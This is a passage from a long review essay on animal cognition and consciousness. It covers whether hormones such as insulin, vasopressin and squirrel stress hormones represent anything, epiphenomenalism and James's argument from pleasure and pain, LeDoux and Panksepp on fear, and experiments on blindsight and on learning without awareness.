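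Rattles therefore raise stress hormones, and raised stress hormones speed up growth. To show that rattles speed up growth only through the hormones, researchers would need a third experiment in which mothers hear rattles while a drug blocks the hormones' effect. The effect of the hormones also depends on when mothers receive them. In an experiment the same group published in 2020, pups whose mothers got cortisol during pregnancy were about 8 per cent lighter at birth but then grew 17 per cent faster than the others. When mothers got cortisol while suckling, their pups grew 35 per cent slower.

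The hormone level relates to conditions well beyond the present stimulus, since the pups will compete for territories months after their mother hears the calls. It was also wrong in the playback experiment, where mothers prepared their pups for crowding although the calls came from a loudspeaker. Crowding plausibly explains why the mechanism exists, since the pattern of selection fits, but the experiments show only how the mechanism works now. Cortisol has many other effects, including the release of stored energy, and predators and hunger can raise it too. It may therefore stand for something more like "hard times" than "many squirrels". Playing predator calls to pregnant females would test this. If their pups grew as fast as those whose mothers heard squirrel calls, the hormone signal would not be specific to crowding.

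### Senders and receivers

The most developed case for counting hormones as representations begins with a question the philosopher David Lewis asked in 1969 about how a signal could acquire a meaning if nobody had agreed on one beforehand. In his simplest game, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses between two acts. Each act suits a different state, and both players win if the receiver picks the right one. They do best if the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver acts accordingly, but it makes no difference which signal goes with which state.

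Lewis's players were rational people. Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), showed that natural selection or simple learning from reward can often lead creatures with no understanding of the game to the same result. On his account, the information in a signal is the change it makes to the probabilities:

information about a state = log₂ [probability of the state given the signal ÷ probability of the state]

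Suppose that one year in four is crowded, and that a mother squirrel's stress hormones are high in 80 per cent of crowded years and 20 per cent of other years. They are then high in 35 per cent of all years, and 57 per cent of the years with high levels are crowded. A high level therefore carries log₂(0.57 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.2 bits, in favour of crowding, and about −0.8 bits in favour of no crowding. The same formula measures how much the signal changes the probability of each action the receiver might take.

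Skyrms's measure applies easily to hormones but handles error badly. It does not count high hormone levels in an uncrowded year as false, because the signal only lowers the probability of such a year. Jonathan Birch raised this objection in 2014 and proposed taking a signal's content from the nearest arrangement in which each state would have its own signal.

On Millikan's theory, a signal represents the condition that normally had to hold for the receiver's response to be beneficial, so the theory can count the mothers that heard recorded rattles as mistaken. Millikan also holds that simple signals both describe and direct. Insulin released at the taste of food would mean roughly "glucose is coming" and "take it up". Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if a signal directs whatever effect it has the function of producing, then all representations would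 be commands, even beliefs. This is because, on Millikan's theory, all representations have receivers with functions.

Withrington's proposal about animal calls, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, adds to Millikan's condition the requirement that a signal can represent only something that normally helps cause the sender to produce it. Squirrels' stress hormones meet this requirement, since crowding leads to rattles and rattles raise the hormones. But glucose that reaches the blood ten minutes after insulin is released cannot have caused that release. If the requirement applied inside the body, anticipatory insulin would represent the food in the mouth instead of the coming glucose. This seems a drawback, because the glucose is what makes early insulin useful.

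### Is the label earned?

On a simple sender-receiver theory, vasopressin represents the concentration of the blood, because the hypothalamus is a sender, the kidney is a receiver and both have evolved functions. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, uses this example to argue that a good theory should not imply that kidneys receive representations. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, sees nothing wrong with this result, since physiologists already describe hormones as signals that organs send to each other.

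Artiga also wants to avoid counting things such as saliva as representations. Saliva passes from the salivary glands to the digestive system and prepares it for food, so it might seem to represent food. One way to exclude it is to require that the link between a signal and its meaning be arbitrary. Many other molecules could have done vasopressin's job if the kidney had receptors for them, while saliva needs the right chemistry to help digestion. Another way is to ask what explains the receiver's success. Food benefits an animal directly, but a signal about food benefits it because the food is there. Insulin, ghrelin and the squirrels' stress hormones pass both tests.

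Burge objects to positing representations in bacteria because biology already explains everything without them, and the same objection applies to vasopressin. Artiga answers that the objection assumes representing is something more than having certain causes, effects and functions. If it is nothing more, the biological and representational explanations do not compete, just as an explanation that mentions H₂O does not make one that mentions water unnecessary. Schulte replies in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* that this does not address the argument that matters, and that nobody has yet shown what the liberal view explains.

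Artiga's answer shows that a complete biological account of vasopressin would not prove that it represents nothing, but it doesn't show that anyone learns something by saying that it represents something. His better argument is about ants. Several species carry their dead out of the nest, but they detect them by different chemicals. A biologist who says only which chemical triggers the carrying misses what the species have in common. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga claims more generally that talk of content helps to explain behaviour and guides research, even for very simple detectors.

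The argument works for insulin. One chow triggers its release by smell and another by some other feature, and the mouse can learn new flavours, so a list of triggers would never be complete. "Nourishment is coming" describes what the triggers share and lets us predict which flavours will become triggers. The argument works less well for vasopressin, which has a few fixed triggers and one main job. Someone who knew these would learn little from being told what the hormone stands for.

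### Triggers and settings

A behaviourist can accept all the findings about insulin and still deny that anything represents the coming glucose. Mice learn to release insulin at a flavour, as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound, and the mouse's history explains why the flavour triggers the release. *Influencing the Insulin System by Placebo Effects* says that the best evidence for hormone conditioning in general comes from insulin and glucose.

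A version of outcome devaluation could test this. The experimenter first plays a tone before each sweet drink containing glucose, until the tone alone makes a mouse release insulin. The mouse then gets the drink in another cage, without the tone and with a calorie-free sweetener in place of the glucose, so that it learns that the drink no longer nourishes. Finally, the experimenter plays the tone without the drink. If insulin rises as much as before, the tone is a trigger that keeps working until the mouse has new experience of the tone itself. If the rise is already smaller on the first trial, the mouse must have linked the tone to the drink and the drink to its effects. That would count strongly against the view that insulin release is only a conditioned reflex.

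Another possibility is that hormones set the values used in learning and choice, rather than standing for anything or triggering particular responses. In Enquist and colleagues' chaining model, the primary value of food can depend on the animal's internal state. Suppose that a rat can either eat or groom, that grooming is worth 1, and that β, which determines how closely choices follow values, is also 1. If eating is worth 0.5 when ghrelin is low, the rat eats 38 per cent of the time. If high ghrelin raises that value to 2.5, the rat eats 82 per cent of the time, although what it knows has not changed.

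This describes hunger well, and it also fits the rats that pressed a lever for sodium when they were short of salt. Hormones help to produce that state, which made sodium more valuable to the rats, and they pressed the lever because they remembered it. The AgRP neurons influence learning as well as choice. Betley and colleagues found that mice came to prefer flavours they had tasted while the experimenters silenced these cells, as though the silencing itself were a reward.

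But hormones do not always set values directly. Dickinson and Dawson's rats had to learn what the sugar solution was worth when they were thirsty, so thirst must have acted partly as a condition they could learn about, much as hunger did for the rats that used it to predict a shock. A hormone that sets a value can also represent something. Leptin changes the value of food, and this is useful only because leptin levels normally correspond to the amount of body fat. Calling leptin only a setting describes its effect on the brain but doesn't explain why that setting suits the animal.

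A hormonal effect that depended on particular facts, and not just on how much the animal wanted something, would be evidence against the view that hormones are settings. The squirrels come closest, because the mother's hormones change how her offspring grow rather than what she wants. Even there, one could call the hormone a setting for growth.

### Brain and gland

If activity in a nerve cell can represent something but a hormone in the blood can't, there should be a relevant difference between the two. The difference isn't chemical, since nerve cells make vasopressin and release it into the blood from their endings, and noradrenaline both carries signals between nerve cells and circulates as a hormone. The signals also cross between body systems. According to Neuroscience News, researchers in Basel found that the insulin released at the sight and smell of a meal depends on a brief inflammatory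 response, which involves the immune system.

Learning does not clearly separate the two either. In *Adaptive short‐term associative conditioning in the pancreatic β‐cell*, Sanchez‐Andres, Pomares and Malaisse (2020) removed clusters of insulin-producing cells from mice and recorded the cells' electrical activity in a dish. One-minute pulses of extra glucose raised this activity by a steady amount. The team then added carbachol, a drug that imitates the signal from the vagus nerve, and washed it out after five minutes. The next glucose pulse produced a response about 60 per cent larger than before, and half an hour later the response was still about 30 per cent larger. Carbachol without glucose had no such effect.

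Sanchez-Andres and colleagues call this associative conditioning, because the cell changes only when two events occur together. The label is generous, since a conditioned animal comes to respond to something that previously had no effect on it, whereas these cells responded more strongly to glucose, which had always affected them. Still, a gland that is more sensitive to glucose for an hour after a nerve signal has been changed by a past event in a way that suits what normally comes next. If the cells also learned to respond to a harmless chemical that regularly came before glucose, there would be no reason left to reserve conditioning for nerve cells.

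The blood can carry less structure than the brain. Each hormone has roughly the same concentration throughout the bloodstream, so at any moment it supplies one number to the whole body. That concentration also changes slowly. Half the insulin in a person's blood takes about five minutes to disappear, while a nerve cell can fire many times in a second. The fly's heading circuit and the Sokoban agent's plans both depend on keeping many values separate. Nothing in the blood can do that, so a hormone cannot be a map or a plan.

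A single nerve cell, such as one of the toad's T5-2 cells or a motor neuron in the spinal cord, has the same limit on the kinds of things it can represent. By the four questions, the hunger hormones have a better claim to represent than either cell, although much of that claim depends on what the brain does with the hormones.

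## Arguments over whether consciousness causes behaviour

Evidence that an animal represents something is not yet evidence that it feels, since people release insulin at mealtimes without feeling it happen. This also holds for more complicated behaviour. Many animals go limp when a predator seizes them. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* (2025) treats going limp as a reflex that needs at most a simple representation of danger. But the timing of getting up again seems to depend on what the animal represents about escape routes and shelter. Even if both claims are true, the animal might be terrified or feel nothing.

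Even if the animal is terrified, its terror may not affect what it does. Philosophers and biologists have argued about this since the 1870s.

### Huxley's whistle

Descartes held that animals are machines without consciousness. The biologist T. H. Huxley, in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), agreed that they are machines but thought they were probably conscious. On his view, the brain produces consciousness, but consciousness has no effect on the brain. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which does not help move the engine.

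Huxley's evidence came partly from injured frogs. If an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord and puts acetic acid on its side, below the cut, the frog wipes the acid off with its foot. If the experimenter holds that leg, the frog uses the other one. Huxley thought the severed part of the cord was not conscious, because people with similar injuries feel nothing below them. A frog without the front part of its brain could still swim, jump round a book and keep its balance on a slowly turning hand.

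He also described a French sergeant with a head wound who every few weeks fell into a strange state that lasted up to thirty hours. During these episodes he showed no sign of pain from pins or electric shocks, yet he dressed, smoked and wrote letters. Once his doctor pulled away each sheet as the sergeant wrote, leaving a last page that was blank except for the signature. The sergeant "corrected" it where the missing words would have been.

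Huxley conceded that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. Huxley's frog without a forebrain starved unless someone put food in its mouth, and the sergeant drank vinegar as readily as water. Both lacked something that normally affects behaviour, which could have been either consciousness or the brain tissue that produces it. William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that Huxley's reasoning from frogs to people also works in reverse. Some of Huxley's contemporaries started from the conscious human brain and concluded that the frog's spinal cord must be conscious too.

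### If physical causes are enough

The modern case for epiphenomenalism depends less on frogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives its central idea, which one can set out in four steps:

1. Every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause. Muscles contract because nerves fire, and nerves fire because of other nerves or the sense organs.
2. An event with a sufficient physical cause does not also have a separate, non-physical cause.
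3. Experiences are not physical events.
4. Experiences therefore do not cause bodily movements.

Step 2 needs a small qualification, because an event can have two sufficient causes. For example, several of Caesar's attackers may each have struck a fatal blow. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every movement anyone makes had two sufficient causes.

Most people find epiphenomenalism absurd, since it seems obvious that we pull a hand off a hot stove because it hurts. Epiphenomenalists answer that the pain and the movement may both be effects of the same nerve activity, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. When the stove is very hot, the hand moves before the pain begins, so pulling away does not require pain. But pain might still affect what the person does later, such as how carefully they approach the stove the next day.

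Another objection is that if epiphenomenalism were true, people could not know about their own experiences. If pain has no effects, it does not cause anyone to say "I am in pain", and people might say it without being in pain. Epiphenomenalists reply that we can learn about a storm from a barometer reading that the storm did not cause. Similarly, the words are reliable as long as the brain state that causes them always produces pain too. The reply is fair, but epiphenomenalists cannot check this link between brain states and experiences, because people would say the same things if it failed.

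### James's argument from pleasure and pain

James thought consciousness had probably evolved because it was useful. He thought the human brain was so sensitive to slight influences that its responses would be hit-or-miss unless consciousness steered them. Consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes a habit. An epiphenomenalist can explain this too, because hesitation may involve brain activity that produces more consciousness, whether or not the consciousness helps.

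His argument from pleasure and pain is harder to answer. It goes as follows:

1. Burns, suffocation and starvation feel bad to nearly everyone, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good.
2. Such a regular and widespread pattern needs an explanation, and the obvious one is natural selection.
3. Selection can favour a feeling only if the feeling affects what an animal does.
4. If epiphenomenalism is true, feelings never affect what an animal does.
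5. Selection therefore cannot have favoured the pattern. A creature that felt delight when it was on fire, but still ran for water, would have left just as many offspring.
6. Epiphenomenalism leaves the pattern unexplained, so it is probably false.

James pointed out that most exceptions to the pattern, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, involve things that are not vital or that not everyone encounters. He cited the physiologist Fick, who remarked that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now have evolved either to hate it or to drink it safely.

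The usual reply to step 3 is that selection can spread a useless trait that comes with a useful one. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the example of the polar bear's coat, whose weight does the bear no good but comes with its warmth. Similarly, selection could have favoured the brain state that makes us avoid fire, and pain could be a by-product of that state.

Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, argues that this reply underestimates James, who knew about by-products. James thought the fear of heights was one, because it varies greatly between people and does more harm than good. The pains that go with threats to life vary less between people. Almost everyone finds a broken leg worse than a pulled hair, and particular needs bring particular feelings, such as a craving for salt when the body is short of it. Biologists usually take complexity and precision of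 this kind as signs of selection.

However, a by-product can be as precise as whatever produces it. A bird's shadow copies every beat of its wings, although selection never acted on shadows. If stronger activity in certain nerves always produced a stronger feeling, selection on the nerves would be enough to make a broken leg feel more intense than a pulled hair, but it would not explain why both feel unpleasant. James's argument is better when it rests on this unpleasantness than on precision.

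The philosopher William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, also has an answer to this. He distinguishes the brain's sensory systems from its reward system, which makes an animal continue or repeat what it is doing. He says "pleasure" refers to whatever feeling the reward system produces. Selection made the two systems work together, so useful things bring pleasure. But if the reward system produced the feeling we now call agony, that feeling would be pleasure on Robinson's definition. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks we know pleasure by how it feels.

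### Who can explain why fire hurts?

James believed that feelings act on the brain, a view now called interactionism when it treats feelings as non-physical. This view has a similar gap. Robinson's *James's Evolutionary Argument* (2014) reports Joseph Corabi's point that selection cannot explain the laws that connect pleasure with approach. If pain makes animals avoid things, selection explains why fire came to cause pain, but not why pain leads to avoidance in the first place.

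Two other positions reject step 3 of the argument from physical causes, the claim that experiences are not physical. Identity theorists say that pain is a brain state, so it has all the effects of that state. Functionalists define pain as whatever state is normally caused by injury and normally leads to avoidance.

| Position | Does pain cause avoidance? | Why does fire hurt and not please? |
|---|---|---|
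| Epiphenomenalism | No | Selection favoured a brain state that happens to produce pain |
| Interactionism | Yes, but then some brain events lack a sufficient physical cause | Selection, given that pain leads to avoidance |
| Identity theory | Yes, because the brain state does | Selection favoured a brain state, and that state is pain |
| Functionalism | Yes, through the brain state that plays the role | A state that made us seek out fire would not be pain |

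The functionalist's answer is the neatest, but it connects pain to avoidance by definition, and critics object that the definition leaves out how pain feels. The identity theorist's answer has a similar weakness, because nobody can yet explain why a particular pattern of nerve activity should be an unpleasant feeling rather than a pleasant one.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that the problem of physical causes returns for functionalists. Pain may involve different brain states in different people or species, so being in pain is not the same thing as being in any one of those states. The physical details of each state seem enough to produce the movement, which leaves nothing for the fact that the state is a pain to contribute. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober replied in 2007 that an experimenter can test whether the tails of parent mice affect their offspring's tails by cutting off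 the parents' tails and leaving their genes alone. Nobody could remove a pain while leaving in place the state that is the pain, so they argued that it makes no sense to demand that pain do something more than that state does.

This seems right if pain is just a physical state. In that case, mentioning pain and mentioning nerve activity are two ways of citing the same cause, so a complete account of the nerves would include every cause of the behaviour. A similar question arose about whether the content of a mental representation causes anything if the physical state that carries it produces the behaviour by itself. James's argument weakens epiphenomenalism, but it gives no reason to prefer interactionism to the view that experience is brain activity.

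Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, take up James's theme. They suggest that if learning to avoid the place where an injury happened requires feeling the pain, a zombie might pull away from the source but would not learn to stay away. They admit that someone who thinks zombies are possible could accuse them of assuming what they need to prove. They are betting that research will find such functions for consciousness, which researchers can test.

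### Fear without the feeling

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux makes a narrower claim than Huxley's, about fear and the behaviour that goes with it. He spent decades tracing how a rat learns that a harmless stimulus, such as a tone, is followed by something painful. When the rat then meets the stimulus again, its heart rate and blood pressure rise, and it freezes. Those responses depend on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that journalists came to call its fear centre.

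LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, says that the amygdala's network is misnamed. He calls it a defensive survival circuit, meaning one that detects threats and starts protective responses. Information about a threat goes to this circuit and separately to the cortex, where it contributes to the feeling of fear. On his account, the feeling and the freezing have a common cause, but the feeling does not cause the freezing. He points out that bacteria also move away from harmful chemicals, and that this can be explained without fear.

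His evidence comes mainly from people. When experimenters showed volunteers threatening images too briefly for them to notice, the amygdala and the body responded, but the volunteers reported no fear, even when pressed. Patients with amygdala damage could still have emotional experiences under some conditions. So the feeling and the bodily responses can occur separately. As with the hot stove, the responses do not require the feeling, but fear may still influence them when someone feels it.

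LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are*, argues that even if a rat feels some kind of rat fear, its freezing and rising heart rate are "mere correlates" of the feeling. He still thinks consciousness has opened up new ways of making decisions and controlling behaviour, so he is not an epiphenomenalist. But he thinks it has done so in different ways in different mammals, and he describes his views on animals as speculation.

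### The case for feelings below the cortex

Jaak Panksepp drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar research. According to *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* (2022), he held that a single system below the cortex produces both defensive behaviour and felt fear, in rats and in people. His main evidence was that animals will work to switch on electrical stimulation of some brain regions and to switch it off in others. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011), he argued that if this did not count as evidence of feeling, he could see no credible way to study mental states in other animals.

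Others have found this test too easy to pass. The chaining model and the Sokoban agent also repeat whatever has brought reward, and few people would conclude that they feel pleasure. To treat the behaviour as evidence that an animal has feelings, the argument also has to rely on the similarity between the animal's brain and a person's.

*Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) collects further evidence for Panksepp's view. In one demonstration, Panksepp asked sixteen graduate students to watch pairs of rats and decide which rat in each pair had lost its cortex soon after birth. Twelve chose wrongly, because the rat without a cortex seemed livelier and more curious. Children born with little or no cortex smile, cry and respond differently to people they know. But LeDoux can accept all of this, since he also says that circuits below the cortex control emotional behaviour.

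Reports from people who have had brain stimulation are more relevant. Surgeons who stimulate the cortex of awake patients produce sensations, movements and memories, but rarely emotions. Stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a small region below the cortex, has made some patients with Parkinson's disease laugh and say that they felt amused. These patients still had a cortex, so their amusement may have depended on it. Other patients cried during the stimulation without feeling sad, which supports LeDoux's position because it shows that emotional expression can occur without the emotion.

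Some of the disagreement is about words. In his book *The Four Realms of Existence*, LeDoux says that a person can feel aroused without a word for the state but needs the word "fear" to feel fear. A 2026 review of the book, also called *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, objects that this would mean that animals and infants cannot feel fear, and that the feeling seems to exist before anyone labels it. If the review is right, a frightened rat might have the unlabelled feeling, and LeDoux's definition of fear would not settle whether that feeling affects what the rat does.

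Other researchers avoid the question. They write of "fear-like" states to leave open whether the animal experiences them, according to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (2025). In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, Adolphs (2026) says that emotional states cause behaviour throughout the animal kingdom, and deliberately sets conscious experience aside. An octopus that expects a threat may camouflage itself, but if the threat is close and severe it squirts ink and flees. An inner state that adjusts the response to the danger could explain this whether or not the octopus feels anything.

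### Dawkins's caution and the argument from a cluster

Marian Stamp Dawkins, an Oxford biologist who studies animal welfare, has long warned against moving from explanations of behaviour to claims about experience. Suppose a hen pushes a heavy door to reach a floor covered in litter. Natural selection may explain why hens want litter, since their ancestors found food by scratching in it. The hen's past rewards may explain why she pushes this door, and a representation of what lies behind it may explain why she pushes before she can see the litter. None of these explanations depends on whether she suffers when the door is locked.

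Dawkins concludes that protecting hens' welfare should not depend on first solving the problem of consciousness, and proposes asking instead whether animals are healthy and have what they want. She does not conclude that hens feel nothing. LeDoux cites her to support his view that caution about how we treat animals does not justify relaxing the standards of evidence for consciousness.

Her caution is a good answer to anyone who treats one clever or emotional-looking behaviour as proof of experience, but it is less effective against an argument from several abilities together. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed looking for consciousness-linked cognitive abilities, which people have only, or much more fully, when they consciously notice a stimulus. If an animal had several of these abilities, and lost them all together when the stimulus was too faint or brief, consciousness might best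 explain the whole group.

A cluster of such abilities could be evidence that a single process produces them. Suppose each of three abilities occurs in half of all species. If they evolved independently, one species in eight would have all three. If a single process produced them, half of all species would. A bee would therefore be four times as likely to have all three if a single process produced them.

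That would be evidence of a common process, but not necessarily of a conscious one. In people, the process might make information available to many parts of the brain at once and normally come with experience. Bees could have a similar process without the experience. LeDoux similarly objects that cognition is not always conscious, so evidence of the abilities is not enough to show consciousness.

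Birch's approach could give a good reason to think that bees are conscious even if consciousness had no effects. Huxley compared consciousness to a steam engine's whistle, and someone who accepts his view can infer a whistle from a working engine if all known engines of that kind have one. The claim that consciousness explains bees' abilities is stronger, because it implies that a bee would lose them without the experience. Evidence for that claim has to start with people, who can say whether they noticed a stimulus, and has to show that they can do something only when they notice it.

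## Experiments on learning and acting without awareness

To test whether a task needs awareness, experimenters can give it to people twice, once with a stimulus they notice and once with the same stimulus hidden. If people do as well the second time, the task does not need awareness of the stimulus. If they do worse, awareness may be necessary, but the cause may instead be that nearly every way of hiding a stimulus also weakens its effect on the brain. The usual way is masking, in which a symbol appears briefly between two meaningless patterns and most people see only the patterns. Experimenters can also hide a rule instead of a stimulus, for example that a puff of air follows one sound but not another.

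### Deciding who was unaware

Both methods depend on finding out what people were aware of, which is difficult. If experimenters ask only at the end, people may have forgotten what they noticed earlier. If they ask "Did you see it?", someone who caught a vague glimpse may say no. Scoring at chance on a short test does not prove that someone knew nothing.

Using test scores to pick out the unaware people after an experiment adds a bias. Suppose 100 people all see the masked symbols dimly, so that each would average 60 per cent on a 20-question test where guessing gives 50 per cent. About 24 of them will get ten or fewer right through bad luck. An experimenter who treats those 24 as unaware may then find that they learn about the symbols, and wrongly report learning without awareness. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem, known as regression to the mean, in *Avoiding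 pitfalls*. They suggest using a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses. Researchers would then need positive evidence that a person knew nothing, not just a lack of evidence that the person knew something.

### Blindsight

People who lose part of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, say that they see nothing in the corresponding part of their visual field. Some can still guess what is there far better than chance, an ability known as blindsight. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, they can tell an X from an O, judge the angle of a line and reach correctly for an object. A childhood road accident left GY, the best-studied patient, blind in most of the right half of his visual field. Another patient, TN, lost the primary visual cortex on both sides after two strokes. In 2008 Beatrice de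 Gelder and colleagues reported that he had walked down a corridor without his stick, steering round obstacles.

If GY and TN have no visual experience of these things, vision can guide pointing and walking without consciousness. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is conscious vision so poor and so unlike ordinary sight that patients do not acknowledge it. His argument, summarised in *The nature of blindsight*, depends on how much evidence a person needs before saying "yes".

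Suppose a light raises the activity in a patient's visual system by one unit on average, and the activity also varies at random with a standard deviation of one unit. If the patient is cautious and says "yes" only when activity is at least 2.5 units above its average level without a light, he will say "yes" to about 7 per cent of the lights and to fewer than 1 per cent of the trials without a light. But if he has to say which of two moments contained the light, he can pick the one with more activity, and he will be right 76 per cent of the time. He would seem to guess well about lights he cannot see, although both answers depend on the same signal.

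GY does lean towards "no". According to *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, this bias disappeared when his choices were "yes" and "guess" instead of "yes" and "no". Other patients' reports also depend on how researchers ask. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing*, first reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, but concluded from a further experiment that she had severely degraded conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, found that a patient called SL seemed to have unconscious vision by one measure of awareness and degraded conscious vision by another.

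But caution cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, GY's sensitivity to the light, once corrected for caution, should be the same in both kinds of task. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found in 1997 that it was higher when he chose which of two moments contained the light than when he said yes or no, whereas in people with normal sight the two agreed. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* also mentions an exclusion task, in which Navindra Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the place where a stimulus had not appeared. In his blind field he tended to name the place where it had appeared, and he did worse as the contrast increased, whereas someone with weak but ordinary sight should do better.

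Phillips can accept this, because he thinks the experience differs in kind from ordinary sight. He is right that a patient's "no" is poor evidence that the patient has no experience at all. But whatever GY experiences in his blind field does not let him use the position of a stimulus to act against his first impulse, as a person with normal sight easily can.

### A gap between the sound and the puff

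If a sound regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, people start to blink at the sound. In delay conditioning the sound continues until the puff arrives. In trace conditioning the sound stops perhaps half a second or a second before the puff, so the brain has to keep a trace of it during the gap. *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* reviews evidence that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to time movements, stores what animals learn in delay conditioning.

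In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared two ways of teaching people to blink at a sound by following it with a puff of air to the eye. In delay conditioning the sound continues until the puff arrives, while in trace conditioning there is a silent gap between them. Volunteers watched a silent film while two sounds played, only one of which came before the puff, and then answered true-or-false questions about how the sounds and puffs were related. In trace conditioning, only those who had noticed the relation learned to blink at the right sound, whereas in delay conditioning people learned whether or not they had noticed it. Patients with amnesia, who usually cannot describe the relation, learned as well as other people in delay conditioning but failed in trace conditioning. Clark and Squire concluded that awareness was necessary only when there was a gap.

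Peter Lovibond and David Shanks reviewed the evidence in 2002 and were not persuaded that anyone had shown conditioning without awareness. Questions at the end of a film may miss knowledge that people had while watching it. Lovibond and colleagues later repeated Clark and Squire's procedure in two experiments and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans*. Many more people learn to blink when experimenters tell them about the relation, which suggests that awareness contributes to the learning rather than merely accompanying it.

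Another explanation for that result is that people who know a puff is coming may blink on purpose. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* raises this possibility, and its title indicates that such blinks are hard to tell from conditioned ones. If so, awareness may add voluntary blinks without being necessary for the conditioned reflex.

Evidence from fear conditioning is also mixed. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, measured two responses in the same people. Skin sweating came to differ between the threatening and safe stimuli in the 16 people who knew which stimulus was dangerous, but not in the 18 who did not. The startle reflex did not depend on that knowledge. Whether learning requires awareness may therefore vary from one response to another, even within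 the same person.

Both sides agree that trace conditioning, in which a short gap separates a sound from the event it predicts, requires awareness in people. This does not show that conscious experience is what lets people connect the two. Remembering a sound for a second may require a kind of brain activity that, in people, usually comes with awareness, and that activity alone could make the connection.

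### Reward learning from symbols nobody sees

Rats and pigeons learn from reward, and the selection-and-learning account holds that this needs no awareness. Researchers can test this directly in people by hiding the stimulus that predicts the reward. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) showed 20 people masked symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds. On each trial, people could play safe and get nothing, or take a risk. Depending on the symbol, the risk won £1, lost £1 or had no effect.

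The volunteers won £7.50 on average, and by the end they were making the better choice 63 per cent of the time. When they were asked afterwards whether two masked symbols were the same or different, they were right 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. They also preferred the winning symbols to the losing ones when they saw them unmasked, although none of them recognised any of the symbols. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, followed a model-free learning rule much like the one for action values in the chaining model. Pessiglione and colleagues concluded that people can learn the value of things they do not consciously see, though far more slowly than if the symbols had been visible.

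Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also reported such learning, but only when people attended to the place where the hidden symbol appeared. Most later experiments did not find it. Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, made pictures harder to see by adding one of four levels of visual noise, and tested 29 people at each level. They estimated how much someone would learn if they could not identify the pictures at all, and found no evidence of any learning.

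Lina Skora has led most of the work since. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) first used a more sensitive version of the original task. In a second experiment, they hid the symbol in a different way that let it overlap in time with the response and the reward, so people didn't have to connect them across a delay. Neither experiment produced learning. Skora and colleagues then ran a registered replication, committing to their methods in advance. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists it as a failed replication.

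Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, looked for learning that might not yet show in people's choices. The heart slows briefly after an error. In this experiment it slowed more after losses than after wins, but only when people had seen the symbol.

Even if people cannot learn about a symbol they don't see, they might be able to use what they learned about it when it was visible. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) tested this in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*. They measured how well people's responses separated the winning symbol from the losing one, with zero meaning not at all. Among the 25 people analysed, the average was 2.90 with visible symbols, which is close to perfect, and 0.03 with masked symbols. The masked result was about 17 times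 more probable if there was no learning than if there was learning of the size the researchers had expected. When the symbols that people had learned while visible were then masked, the average fell to −0.26, again not reliably different from zero.

Perhaps 70 trials were too few to make the responses automatic. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, therefore trained people for 400 trials to take or pass up ice creams according to the symbol shown. They then changed the value of some of the ice creams. If people were responding out of habit, they should do better when the old response was still correct. The table gives the percentage of correct responses among the 75 people analysed.

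| The ice cream | Correct response | Symbol visible | Symbol masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still valuable | Take | 86 | 46 |
| Newly valuable | Take | 54 | 44 |
| Still worthless | Pass | 86 | 56 |
| Newly worthless | Pass | 67 | 56 |

The visible symbols triggered habits, since people did much worse when the correct response had changed. The masked symbols did not trigger habits, and people merely passed a little more often than they took. This is surprising because many psychologists have assumed that habits need awareness less than any other behaviour does.

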